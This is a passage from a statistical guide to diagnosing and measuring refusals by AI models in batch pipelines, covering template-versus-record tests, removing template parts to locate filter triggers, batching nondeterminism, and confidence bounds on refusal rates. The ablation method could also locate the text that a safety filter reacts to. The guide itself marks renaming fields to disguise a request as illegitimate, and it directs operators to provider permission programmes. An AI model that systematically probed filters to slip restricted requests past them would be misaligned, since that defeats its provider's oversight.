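Nearly all the variation in Nova Pro's refusals came from one framing, whereas Opus 4.7 refused almost every request regardless of framing. An operator who had tested only the baseline would have considered Nova Pro safe to use. All the prompts were about biology, so these figures can't show whether the framing that caused Nova Pro's refusals would also cause them on other subjects.

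Telling a model who is asking can make it refuse more often. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) added a fixed opening that claimed legal authority to harmless requests and tested them on four small open models. The opening made refusals significantly more common, and the effect was much stronger in French than in German. A court that adds such an opening to prevent refusals should compare refusal rates with and without it in every language it uses.

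Records can also trigger refusals without a template. In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) typed 500 health questions into Fable 5 in its first four days, with no system prompt. The filter sent 243 of them (48.6%) to the fallback model. It rerouted 32 of 36 questions about cancer but only one of 55 about diagnosis or treatment. "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" triggered it, but the same question about high blood pressure did not. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 95 of the 500 questions, only 25 of which Fable 5 had rerouted. A list of records that trigger refusals with one provider may therefore be of little use with another.

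The team could not tell whether the filter was reacting to the type of question or to its vocabulary, because questions about treatment rarely named a disease. Logs from a running pipeline have the same weakness. If one hospital's reports go through one template and another's through a second, a difference in refusals could come from the reports or the templates. The operator has to send the same reports through both templates to separate the two effects.

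### Crossing templates with records

Suppose the Västmanland template has worked for months, but refusals appear after the operator expands it. The provider's rules permit the work. The operator sends 200 real reports and 200 neutral ones through both the old and the new template, making 800 requests in all. An operator without an old template can use a one-sentence instruction for the same task instead.

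The neutral records should have the same format and length as the real ones and deal with a subject that no filter covers, such as a broken lamp in a waiting room. It isn't enough for them to be harmless, because a harmless record can still fall within a subject that a filter covers, as the question about protein did.

The real reports should come mainly from the strata where refusals occurred, because a random sample of 200 would contain only about two reports from a stratum that makes up 1% of the stream. If the operator picks reports because the new template failed on them, both templates have to process them again. Otherwise the comparison is biased against the new template, because its results were selected for being failures and the old template's were not.

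The operator should send the four groups in mixed order within the same hour, from the same account and to the same model. If the old template ran on Monday and the new one on Thursday, a change to the filter on Wednesday would look like an effect of the template.

The table gives four possible results, as the number of refusals out of 200.

| Old template, neutral records | Old template, real records | New template, neutral records | New template, real records | Most likely cause |
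|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 199 | 200 | The new template alone |
| 0 | 36 | 0 | 38 | The records alone |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 38 | The new template combined with some of the records |
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | Something outside both, such as a suspended account or a changed filter |

Suppose the operator gets the third result. The new template raises the refusal rate from 1% to 19% with real reports but doesn't change it with neutral reports. Statisticians call the difference between these two effects, 18 percentage points, the interaction. It measures the refusals that occur only when the new template and the real reports are combined. Testing the new template only on made-up neutral reports would have missed these refusals, as would testing the real reports only with the old template.

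Where the table shows no refusals in 200 requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. That uncertainty hardly matters next to a rate of 19%, but 200 records per group would be far too few to detect a problem that affected one record in a thousand.

The operator should also read the 38 refused reports. If 35 of them describe overdoses, the next round can use only overdose reports, so that each request provides more information about the cause.

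### Removing one part at a time

Suppose the new template differs from the old one in four parts: a sentence about the model's role, a list of maximum and lethal doses, three worked examples and an "evidence" field. The operator makes four versions, each missing a different one of these parts, and sends the same 200 real reports through each version.

| Version of the new template | Refusals out of 200 |
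|---|---|
| Complete | 38 |
| Without the role sentence | 37 |
| Without the dose list | 3 |
| Without the worked examples | 36 |
| Without the "evidence" field | 39 |

Most of the refusals evidently require the dose list. To confirm this, the operator adds the list alone to the old template. If that gives about 35 refusals, the list and the reports are enough to cause the problem.

Removing parts one at a time doesn't always reveal what triggers a refusal. Suppose a template moved to Claude contains both a "reasoning" field and a "thinking" field in a tool description, and either one triggers the filter. Removing one leaves the other in place, so neither appears to matter until each is added alone to a clean template. If two parts instead push the score over the limit only together, removing either one stops the refusal, but adding either one alone doesn't cause one. With four parts, removing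 each part in turn and adding each one alone takes eight versions, compared with sixteen for all combinations.

Removing half the text at a time is quicker in a long template. If one sentence out of 32 is responsible, five rounds of halving will find it. When the new template fails on nearly all neutral records, the operator can also save requests by testing each version on only five records. If a version still caused refusals half the time, all five records would get through only once in 32 attempts.

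After finding the cause, the operator has to decide whether the template needs that text. For example, the model could extract the medicine and the dose from each report, and an ordinary program could then compare them with the dose list, so the list would never reach the filter. Any such change needs testing on reports with known answers, since a shorter template may cause fewer refusals but more mistakes.

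### When the refusal is correct

The tests identify what triggers a refusal, but they can't show whether the provider was wrong to refuse. The operator should check the provider's rules for that before sending hundreds of test requests. On Fable 5, Anthropic restricts virology, toxicology, drug design, building exploits or malware, and a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced AI models. If a toxicology laboratory finds that its records trigger refusals with both templates, it has no fault to repair. Repeated attempts could also lead the provider to withdraw the operator's access, as OpenAI's rules on high-risk requests allow.

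The right response is then to apply for permission or use another route. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field access to Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. Security teams doing defensive work can apply to a similar programme for Claude Opus models.

Whether a model should refuse a record can depend on the template. Maskey and colleagues counted it as a mistake to refuse to label the words in a harmful text, but considered it defensible to refuse to write a message based on such a text, because the message could repeat the harmful content. An operator with a file of threatening letters can reasonably expect a model to sort them by type, but should expect some refusals if the template asks for a more persuasive version of each.

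Changing a template to avoid refusals is legitimate if the operator is really asking the model for less. Dropping the dose list meets this condition, and so does asking for a short explanation instead of the full reasoning. Renaming the "reasoning" field while still asking for every step would only disguise the request. One test is whether the operator would be comfortable describing the change to the provider.

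Requests in Anthropic's safety margin are harder to classify. The filter blocks them by design, even though the rules permit the work and Anthropic considers the requests very likely harmless. No fault in the template or the record explains such a refusal, and removing words may only move the request across a limit that Anthropic can change the next day. The operator can report these cases, which Anthropic says it uses to narrow its filters, but will need another way to process the records in the meantime.

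## Measuring how much refusals vary from run to run

In the template tests in the previous section, the operator sent each request once. If the operator sent the same requests again, the model might answer some it had refused and refuse some it had answered. Before trusting a comparison between two templates, the operator needs to know how much the refusal count would change if the same test were repeated.

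### Why an identical request can get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program running the model usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "Yes" has a probability of 70% and the first word of a refusal has 30%, about three runs in ten will start with a refusal. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is.

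Identical requests often get different answers even at temperature 0, where the program always picks the token with the highest score, because the scores themselves vary slightly. Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example using 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰. Adding the first two gives 10²⁰, because 0.1 is too small to register, and adding the third then gives 0. Adding the two large numbers first and then 0.1 gives 0.1.

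The order of additions changes because a server processes requests from many users together, in groups whose size depends on traffic. Engineers also call these groups batches, but they are unrelated to the batch jobs that an operator submits. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sum of four numbers. If a request is alone on the server, two parts of the chip add *a* + *b* and *c* + *d* separately and then combine the results. If four requests arrive together, one part of the chip adds all four numbers of a request in sequence. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is. This changes the answer only when two tokens are almost tied, but the model then generates every later token from a different preceding text.

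Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the team switched to batch-invariant computation, which adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

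Repeated runs have far fewer places to diverge in a one-word classification than in a 1,000-token biography, and the first few words usually show whether a response is a refusal. Most of the variation in this test would not have affected a pipeline that only needed a "Yes" or "No".

### What deterministic serving costs

In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary computation and 42 seconds with the better of two batch-invariant versions. Measurements from 2026 range widely. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more delay on a fixed combination of hardware and software. In *LLM-42* (2026), the server's output fell by 56% when a single request needed a deterministic answer, because a group of eleven had to go through the slower computation. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%. Their own system pads each batch with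 dummy entries to keep its size constant while the model writes. It processed 15% to 324% more than batch-invariant computation, though it was usually still slower than ordinary serving.

Software described as deterministic doesn't always produce identical scores. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running open models. With a Llama model, vLLM's mode gave identical scores in every comparison. With a Gemma model, the scores matched in only 193 or 242 of 296 comparisons between different batches, depending on which software component handled part of the calculation. Most such differences are probably too small to change a word.

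Operators who run an open model on their own machines can make its output deterministic if they accept the overhead. Customers of a commercial service usually can't. Some can't even set the temperature, so they can only measure how much the output varies. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) notes that the newer Claude models in its tests, including Haiku 5.5, the cheap model for bulk work, accept no sampling settings.

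### How often batching changes a refusal

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) combines four studies of whether the server's batching changes refusals. All four used temperature 0, so random sampling did not affect the results.

The first study sent the same prompts to three small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, in batches of different sizes. The safety prompts were harmful requests, attempts to trick the model and questions about social bias, and the rest tested ordinary knowledge and reasoning. With automatic scoring, the label changed for 0.51% of the safety prompts and 0.14% of the others. A reviewer then read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real. Most of the rest were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at about 0.16%, or roughly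 one prompt in 600.

The second study covered 15 models and found rates from 0.00% to 2.39%. A model's rate correlated strongly (0.91) with how often batching changed the wording of its answers at all, which an operator can easily check by sending the same requests twice and comparing the texts. The type of safety training didn't predict which models changed most. Of the 240 changes with a clear direction, 159 went from an answer to a refusal and 81 from a refusal to an answer. The study counted all these changes by pattern matching, without the manual review that had rejected almost three-quarters of the candidates in the first study, so the true rates may be much lower.

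The third study tested whether it matters which other requests share the batch. It found no overall effect, but it could detect only differences of about 4.7 percentage points or more. Kadadekar could also confirm in only 22.1% of cases that requests had run together, so a small effect remains possible.

In the fourth study, Kadadekar tested the cause directly by rerunning 55 prompts whose labels had changed in the first study, using one type of server. Ordinary computation changed 22 of the 55 labels, while batch-invariant computation changed none and produced identical texts. This is good evidence that the order of additions caused the changes on that type of server. The rate of 22 in 55 can't be used to estimate how often labels change for ordinary prompts, because Kadadekar selected these prompts for being unstable.

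The correction to 0.16% depends on one reviewer's judgement, and a single author carried out the whole project. The local tests and the batch-invariant test used only very small models. None of the four studies covers the large models and server clusters that run commercial services.

### Seeds, temperatures and commercial models

Random draws add more variation than batching does. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. It ran each request at four temperatures, using five seeds (the numbers that start the random draws) at each temperature. A language model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

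At temperature 0, between 4.9% and 12.0% of requests received more than one label in five runs, depending on the model. At temperature 1.0, the range was 12.6% to 23.6%. For every model, at least 72% of requests kept the same label across all 20 runs.

These figures are much higher than Kadadekar's partly because Larsen counted a request as unstable if any of its runs differed. Using three labels also raised the figures. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the share of requests that changed across the 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Some of the remaining changes came from the judge. For 154 requests, one Qwen model gave identical text in all five runs at temperature 0, but the judge's labels varied for nine of those requests. An operator who uses a model as a judge can test it the same way, by comparing its labels for identical answers.

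Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 runs agreed. Stability varied by topic, with 89.3% of requests involving copyright unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing a copyrighted text is harmful.

Commercial models show both kinds of behaviour. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to rate the scientific credibility of a claim that migration erodes the genetic interests of ethnic groups. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Chat, accessed through the API at temperature 0, refused 6 of 20 identical requests in November 2025 and 3 of 20 in February 2026. The difference between those counts could easily be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.1 refused all 15 requests on Anthropic's website and none of the 20 sent through the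 API.

GPT-5.1 Chat was evidently close to the threshold for refusing this request. Rounding may not be the only reason its responses varied, since the provider could also have sent some requests to different versions of the model. Opus 4.1 was consistent in each setting, so a difference between the settings, such as the system prompt, probably determined whether it refused. A pipeline operator who tested a task on the website would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the API.

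Desyatirikov tested Claude Fable 5.1 for hidden marks in its text and, as a by-product, collected a large set of repeated refusals. The model had to copy a sentence containing a 40-digit number and add the name of a fruit. When the number was written normally, Anthropic's filter refused none of 2,304 requests. When the digits were separated by spaces, it refused 3,875 of 8,840 (44%) and gave "cyber" as the policy area. When the number had 25 spaced digits instead of 40, it refused only 6 of 4,608.

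The refusals also depended on details of the record. In the 40-digit test, the first round of requests produced between 78 and 177 refusals depending on the final digit, although the other 39 digits never changed. In a test with 28 digits, the filter refused one combination of opening words and number every time and others only sometimes. Each request carried a random identifier, so the repeats weren't identical, and the identifier may have pushed some of them over the filter's limit.

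### Why noise matters mainly near the limit

The danger score from the previous section can include this variation as a small random amount *e* that differs from run to run. The filter or model then refuses when *t* + *r* + *e* > *c*, where *t* is the template's contribution, *r* is the record's and *c* is the limit.

Suppose *e* is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The model then refuses a request exactly at the limit in half of its runs. It refuses a request one point below the limit in 16% of runs, one three points below in 0.1%, and one three points above in 99.9%. A template that adds ten points to every record produces refusals in practically every run.

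Deterministic computation removes part or all of *e* but doesn't change *t*, *r* or *c*. It lets engineers reproduce a failure and test a correction against it, but it doesn't make failures rarer. Qin and colleagues point out that a system that always returned the same meaningless token would be perfectly deterministic.

Determinism can make failures more correlated. Suppose 1,000 records contain identical text, as automatically generated reports might, and the model refuses this text in 30% of runs on an ordinary server. It would refuse about 300 of the records. On a deterministic server, it would refuse either all 1,000 or none, and sending the same request again would not change the result.

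### Running 500 records ten times

To measure the variation in a real pipeline, an operator can draw 500 records at random and send each through the template ten times, for a total of 5,000 requests. The model and account should stay the same, as in the template tests, but the operator should spread the ten runs over a day to capture different levels of traffic. The operator should also turn off any cache that returns stored answers, since it would make the pipeline look more consistent than it is.

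If the template normally adds a timestamp or an identifier to each request, the operator can keep that value fixed to isolate the variation in the model and the server, or let it change to measure the variation that the pipeline will have in production.

Suppose two pipelines each process 500 records and refuse 2% of them on average. Pipeline A refuses the same ten records in every run and never refuses the other 490. In pipeline B, every record has a 2% chance of being refused in each run. A single run would produce about ten refusals in either pipeline, so distinguishing them takes repeated runs. Ten runs would be enough to show whether the same records are refused each time.

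| Times refused in ten runs | Records in pipeline A | Records expected in pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 490 | 409 |
| Once | 0 | 83 |
| Twice | 0 | 8 |
| Three to nine times | 0 | Fewer than 1 |
| All ten times | 10 | 0 |

Each pipeline produces about 100 refusals in 5,000 requests. In pipeline A they all come from the same ten records, so the operator should read those records to find out what they have in common. In pipeline B the refusals are spread over about 91 records, which probably have nothing in common. Retrying a refused request there would usually work.

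The operator should also compare the total number of refusals in each of the ten runs. In pipeline B, most runs would have between 4 and 16. If nine runs had about 10 and one had 60, something would have affected many records at once, such as a temporary change to the filter. Averaging the ten runs for each record would hide this.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of any single record's refusal rate. A record refused all ten times could still have a true refusal rate as low as 74%, and one never refused could have a rate as high as 26%. The pattern across all 500 records is much more reliable.

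### Splitting the variance

Most pipelines fall between A and B, and the operator can describe a pipeline's position between them with one number. To calculate it, the operator first scores each refusal as 1 and each answer as 0. If the average refusal rate is *p*, the total variance of these scores is *p*(1 − *p*). For a rate of 2%, that is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196.

Part of this variance comes from differences between runs of the same record. If a record is refused in a share *q* of its runs, the variance across those runs is *q*(1 − *q*). The operator averages this over all 500 records and multiplies by 10/9 to correct for the slight underestimate that comes from using only ten runs. The rest of the total variance comes from differences between records. Its share of the total is the intraclass correlation for repeated runs of the same record, which is 1 in pipeline A and 0 in pipeline B.

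Suppose that in a third pipeline, five records are refused all ten times, 25 are refused twice and the other 470 are never refused. The average refusal rate is again 2%. Only the 25 records refused twice contribute to the run part, which is (25 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 500) × 10/9, or about 0.0089. That is 45% of the total, and differences between records account for the other 55%.

Wuhrmann and colleagues' Swiss court experiment put the run part at 27%. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found intraclass correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 on a test of programming ability, which implies run parts of 5% to 41%. Programming scores aren't refusals, but in both cases repeating the same records reduces only the run part of the uncertainty, so it can't make up for having too few records. In the third pipeline, running the same 500 records an unlimited number of times would still leave 55% of the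 variance of a single run. Repeated runs help identify what kind of refusals a pipeline has, but adding records is a better way to estimate the refusal rate.

The same method can include the template as another source of variance. Suppose the operator sends each of 500 records through each of four templates ten times. Ten records are refused every time in every template, and 20 borderline records are refused half the time in every template. Another 40 records are refused every time, but only in the fourth template. The refusal rate is 4% in each of the first three templates and 12% in the fourth, for an average of 6%. Apart from small corrections for the limited number of runs, the total variance of 0.0564 splits as follows.

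| Source of variation | How to calculate it | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Variance of the 500 records' average rates | 0.0314 | 56% |
| Template | Variance of the four templates' average rates | 0.0012 | 2% |
| Run | Average of *q*(1 − *q*) over all pairs of template and record | 0.0100 | 18% |
| Combination of template and record | What remains of the total | 0.0138 | 24% |

The template's share is only 2%, although the fourth template tripled the refusal rate. That template caused refusals for only 40 of the records, so most of its effect appears in the last row. If it had caused refusals for all 500, the template's share would have been 86%. A small template share, like the weak effect of wording that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found, therefore doesn't show that every template is safe.

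The last row is also why the runs have to be repeated. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs in its own tests and notes that a design with one run per combination can't separate such combined effects from noise. With a single run, a record refused only in the fourth template could be one of the 40 or a borderline record that happened to fail there.

The effects of records, wordings and runs shrink as a test includes more of them, but the effects of the choice of model, temperature and scoring method don't average out however many requests the operator sends (*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, 2026). An operator who changes the model, temperature or scoring method has to repeat the measurement.

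## Estimating the refusal rate and its uncertainty

Suppose an operator sends 2,000 randomly chosen records through each of 50 templates, 100,000 requests in all, and gets no refusals. The true refusal rate could still be above zero. The upper limit on that rate depends on what the operator wants to predict, because that determines what counts as one observation.

### What counts as one observation

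If the operator wants to know whether the next record will get an answer under one fixed template, each of the 2,000 records sent through that template is an observation. If the question is about one stratum, only records from that stratum count. Overdose reports made up 1% of the stream in the Västmanland example, so 2,000 records would include about 20 of them.

If an operator with 50 templates wants to know whether the model will refuse nearly every record sent through a 51st, each existing template is one observation, so the operator has 50. Sending more records through each template doesn't add observations, because a handful is enough to show that a template fails on nearly every record.

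Published tests often leave the unit unclear. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% confidence interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and a user receives only one. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate the rate a user would experience.

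### The rule of three

If the true refusal rate is *p* and records are independent, the chance that *n* records in a row all get answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had operated on more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

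| What the operator wants to predict | Observations without a refusal | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of the next record under one of the 50 templates | 2,000 records | 0.15% |
| Refusal of the next overdose report under that template | 20 overdose reports | 14% |
| Wholesale refusal of the next new template | 50 templates | About 6% |

The second row uses the exact formula because 20 is too few for the approximation. The 0.15% figure holds even for the worst of the 50 templates, since that template was also run on 2,000 records without a refusal.

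Dividing 3 by all 100,000 requests gives 0.003%, which does not correctly answer any question in the table. If these 50 templates carry equal traffic, 0.003% is a valid bound on their average refusal rate. But the average would also be 0.003% if the model refused 0.15% of the records for one template and none for the other 49. Quoting 0.003% for a single template could therefore understate its refusal rate by a factor of 50.

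The figure is even less useful for a new template. Suppose the model would refuse 3% of the templates the operator might write. The chance that 50 of them all work is 0.97⁵⁰, or 22%, whether the operator tests each with 20 records or 2,000. The operator needs 299 working templates to get the bound below 1%, and 2,995 to get it below 0.1%.

These bounds also assume that the tested templates resemble future ones and are independent of each other. Kaur argues that an expert who tries to provoke harmful answers with a hundred prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has run only one trial. Likewise, fifty templates that an engineer produced by editing a single original may amount to little more than one observation.

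### How much correlated records are worth

The intraclass correlation, which the previous section used for repeated runs of one record, also describes how alike the outcomes are within one template. It is the variance between templates as a share of the total:

*ρ* = variance between templates / (variance between templates + variance within templates)

If every template has the same refusal rate, *ρ* is 0. If each template refuses either everything or nothing, *ρ* is 1.

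To see what this does to precision, score each refusal as 1 and each answer as 0, and call the variance of one score *σ*². The sum of *m* scores from one template has a variance made up of *m* individual variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each equal to *ρσ*². The total is *mσ*² × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]. With independent records it would be *mσ*², so the correlation multiplies the variance by

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

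*Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (Kish et al., 1975) includes this derivation. According to *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* (Kalton, Brick and Lê), Leslie Kish coined the term "design effect" in 1965. Dividing the number of records by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

With 2,000 records per template and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 1,999 × 0.2, or about 401. The 100,000 records are therefore equivalent to about 250 independent ones for estimating the average refusal rate across all the templates the operator might use.

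| Templates | Records per template | Total requests | Effective sample size at a correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 250 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 208 |
| 500 | 200 | 100,000 | 2,451 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 100,000 | 20,833 |

The first two rows differ by 99,000 requests but only 42 effective observations. This is because one cluster is worth at most 1/*ρ* independent observations, according to a formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026). At a correlation of 0.2, that limit is five, and sixteen records from one template are already worth four.

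Real pipelines rarely spread their traffic evenly across templates. If one template handles 90,000 of the 100,000 records and the other 49 share the rest, the average is still 2,000 per template, but most records belong to the large one. *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri, 1999) derives a version of the formula that uses a weighted average of cluster sizes. If all records have equal weight, this average is the sum of the squared sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. Here it is about 81,000, and the 100,000 records provide about as much information as six independent ones.

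Published correlations vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026) put 120 prompts to four models five times each and found a correlation of 0.258 within prompts, which reduced the effective sample size from 2,400 answers to 407. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a correlation of 0.171 reduced the effective sample size from 8,830 responses to about 1,716 and made the published confidence intervals about 2.3 times too narrow. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) generated about 45 maintenance questions from each rule and found a correlation of roughly 0.9. Accounting for this correlation increased the margin of error on a model's accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, and the differences between the top models were no longer statistically significant.

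None of those three measured refusals, but the results of Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues allow a rough calculation with models, instead of templates, as the clusters. The refusal rates of their sixteen models on the offensiveness task imply a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, the roughly 750,000 answers collected on the task provide only as much information about the average refusal rate of similar models as fewer than 30 independent answers would. The correlation across one operator's templates could be much higher or lower, so the 0.2 used here is only an illustration.

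### Intervals when one template fails

Suppose the model refuses all 2,000 records from one of the 50 templates and none from the other 49. The observed refusal rate is 2%. Treating the records as independent gives a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, which is far too small.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed using clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, when testing language models. The calculation takes each record's deviation, the difference between its score and the overall average. It multiplies the deviations for every pair of records in the same template, adds up the products, divides the sum by the square of the total number of records, and adds the result to the ordinary variance. If the records in a template tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On a reading test with several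 questions about each passage, Miller's clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. In the example with 50 templates, the clustered standard error is 1.98 percentage points, 45 times the ordinary one.

The cluster bootstrap avoids a formula. The operator draws 50 templates at random from the 50 tested, allowing repeats, and keeps all the records of each template drawn. The refusal rate in this new set is

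resampled rate = refusals in the drawn templates / records in the drawn templates

After repeating this 10,000 times, the operator takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the resampled rates.

| Method | 95% interval for the refusal rate |
|---|---|
| All records treated as independent | 1.9% to 2.1% |
| Clustered standard error | −1.9% to 5.9% |
| Cluster bootstrap | 0% to 6% |
| Exact interval for 1 failure in 50 templates | 0.05% to 10.6% |

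Clustered errors and the bootstrap both do badly here because they depend on a single failed template. Their lower limits are impossible, since a refusal rate can't be negative and can't be zero once a template has failed, and their upper limits are too low. The exact interval works because each template in the example failed or succeeded as a whole, so the operator can count templates instead of records.

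When templates refuse some of their records, the operator needs a model that allows for different rates. In the beta-binomial model, each template has its own refusal rate *q*, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1:

*q* ~ Beta(*dθ*, *d*(1 − *θ*))

refusals among *n* records ~ Binomial(*n*, *q*)

Here *θ* is the average refusal rate over all possible templates, and *d* controls how similar the templates are. The intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + *d*), so a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to *d* = 4. To fit the model, a program can try thousands of combinations of *θ* and *d*, weight each by how well it predicts the observed counts, and find the range of *θ* that contains 95% of the weight.

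Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, replied to Miller with a simulation of small tests. Of the methods they compared on clustered data, only the one based on this model produced 95% intervals that contained the true value about 95% of the time at every sample size. Clustered standard errors and the bootstrap produced intervals that were too narrow. The comparison favoured the model-based method because the data were generated from the model it assumes, but it also performed reasonably well when they varied the average success rate. Miller had recommended his formulas for tests with many questions, and both clustered standard errors and the bootstrap improve as the number of clusters grows. For an operator, the relevant sample size is therefore 50 templates, however many records each one processed.

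Later work has mostly made these methods easier to apply. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that computes clustered standard errors. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts with similar meanings when the clusters aren't known in advance, and estimates one success rate per group. An operator could use this method to find unlabelled strata, but would have to reweight the groups by their share of the traffic because the method weights them equally.

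Estimates of the correlation can also depend on the estimator. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) compares two standard estimators and finds that they give different results when correlation is stronger within some clusters than others. Such variation is likely with refusals, where one template may fail on everything and another only on a single topic.

### When there are no refusals at all

If none of 100,000 requests is refused, the variance is zero both between and within templates, so the correlation is 0/0 and therefore undefined. The clustered standard error is zero, and so is the refusal rate in every bootstrap sample. Both methods therefore give a confidence interval of zero width, even though this is when the operator has the least information about how failures cluster.

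The beta-binomial model still gives an upper bound, but only if the operator assumes a correlation. A common shortcut is to put the effective sample size into the rule of three. Kaur advises against this, and the example with 50 templates shows how far the shortcut can differ from the full model.

| Assumed correlation | Upper bound on the average rate, from 3 / effective sample size | Upper bound from the beta-binomial model |
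|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.24% |
| 0.9 | 5.4% | About 3% |
| 1 | 6% | About 6% |

At a correlation of 0.2, the two bounds differ by a factor of five because they correspond to different kinds of failure. The beta distribution with *d* = 4 includes many templates with low refusal rates, such as 0.5%, which 2,000 records would almost certainly reveal. Finding no refusals is therefore strong evidence that the average refusal rate is low.

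Suppose instead that most templates cause no refusals, but a few cause the model to refuse 20% of their records. The correlation is again about 0.2. After fifty templates with no refusals, there is still up to a 6% chance that a new template causes them, so the average refusal rate could be as high as 6% × 20%, or 1.2%. Both descriptions are compatible with 100,000 answers and no refusals, so we can't tell from the test results which is right.

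The beta-binomial model can be badly misleading about wholesale refusals. With an assumed correlation of 0.2, it gives a chance of no more than 0.025% that a new template loses more than half its records, while counting templates gives 6%. The lower figure comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve, so an operator worried about wholesale refusals should count templates, which is the same as assuming a correlation of 1.

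For the average rate, the operator can take a correlation from an earlier test that did produce refusals and show how the bound changes as that correlation varies. A bound is also a poor forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when used in later calculations. An operator who budgets for 6% of new templates to fail may spend far too much on backup capacity.

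The alternative is a Bayesian estimate, which combines the test results with a prior, meaning what the operator believed beforehand. Priors meant to be neutral can give different estimates. After 50 clean templates, a uniform prior gives an expected failure rate of 1.9%, and the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 1.0%. It is better to base the prior on real experience and state what that experience was. If the model refused 2 of the operator's previous 200 templates, adding the 50 clean ones gives an expected rate of 2 in 250, or 0.8%, with an upper limit of about 1.9%. Combining the two sets is reasonable only if the old templates did similar work under similar filters.

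### Choosing which records to test

A purely random sample spends most of its requests on ordinary records. The operator can instead divide the stream into strata, test more records from the rare and sensitive ones, and correct for this afterwards. The overall rate is then

overall rate = sum over strata of (share of the stream × refusal rate in the stratum)

Suppose the operator tests the Västmanland template on 2,000 reports.

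| Stratum | Share of the stream | Reports in a random sample | Reports in the stratified sample | Refusals in the stratified sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdoses | 1% | 20 | 600 | 90 (15%) |
| Self-harm and violence | 4% | 80 | 600 | 12 (2%) |
| Everything else | 95% | 1,900 | 800 | 0 |

The raw rate is 102 in 2,000, or 5.1%, which would greatly exaggerate the problem. The reweighted rate is 0.01 × 15% + 0.04 × 2% + 0.95 × 0% = 0.23%.

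For overdose reports, the stratified sample gives a 95% interval of 12% to 18% for the refusal rate. A random sample would probably have included about three refusals among 20 overdose reports, giving an interval of 3% to 38%.

Over-sampling usually makes the overall estimate less precise. Kalton and colleagues give the example of a survey that interviews 1,000 people in each of two regions, one of which has 80% of the country's population. Those 2,000 interviews estimate the national average only as precisely as a simple random sample of 1,471 people would. By the same formula, the 2,000 stratified reports are equivalent to a simple random sample of about 880.

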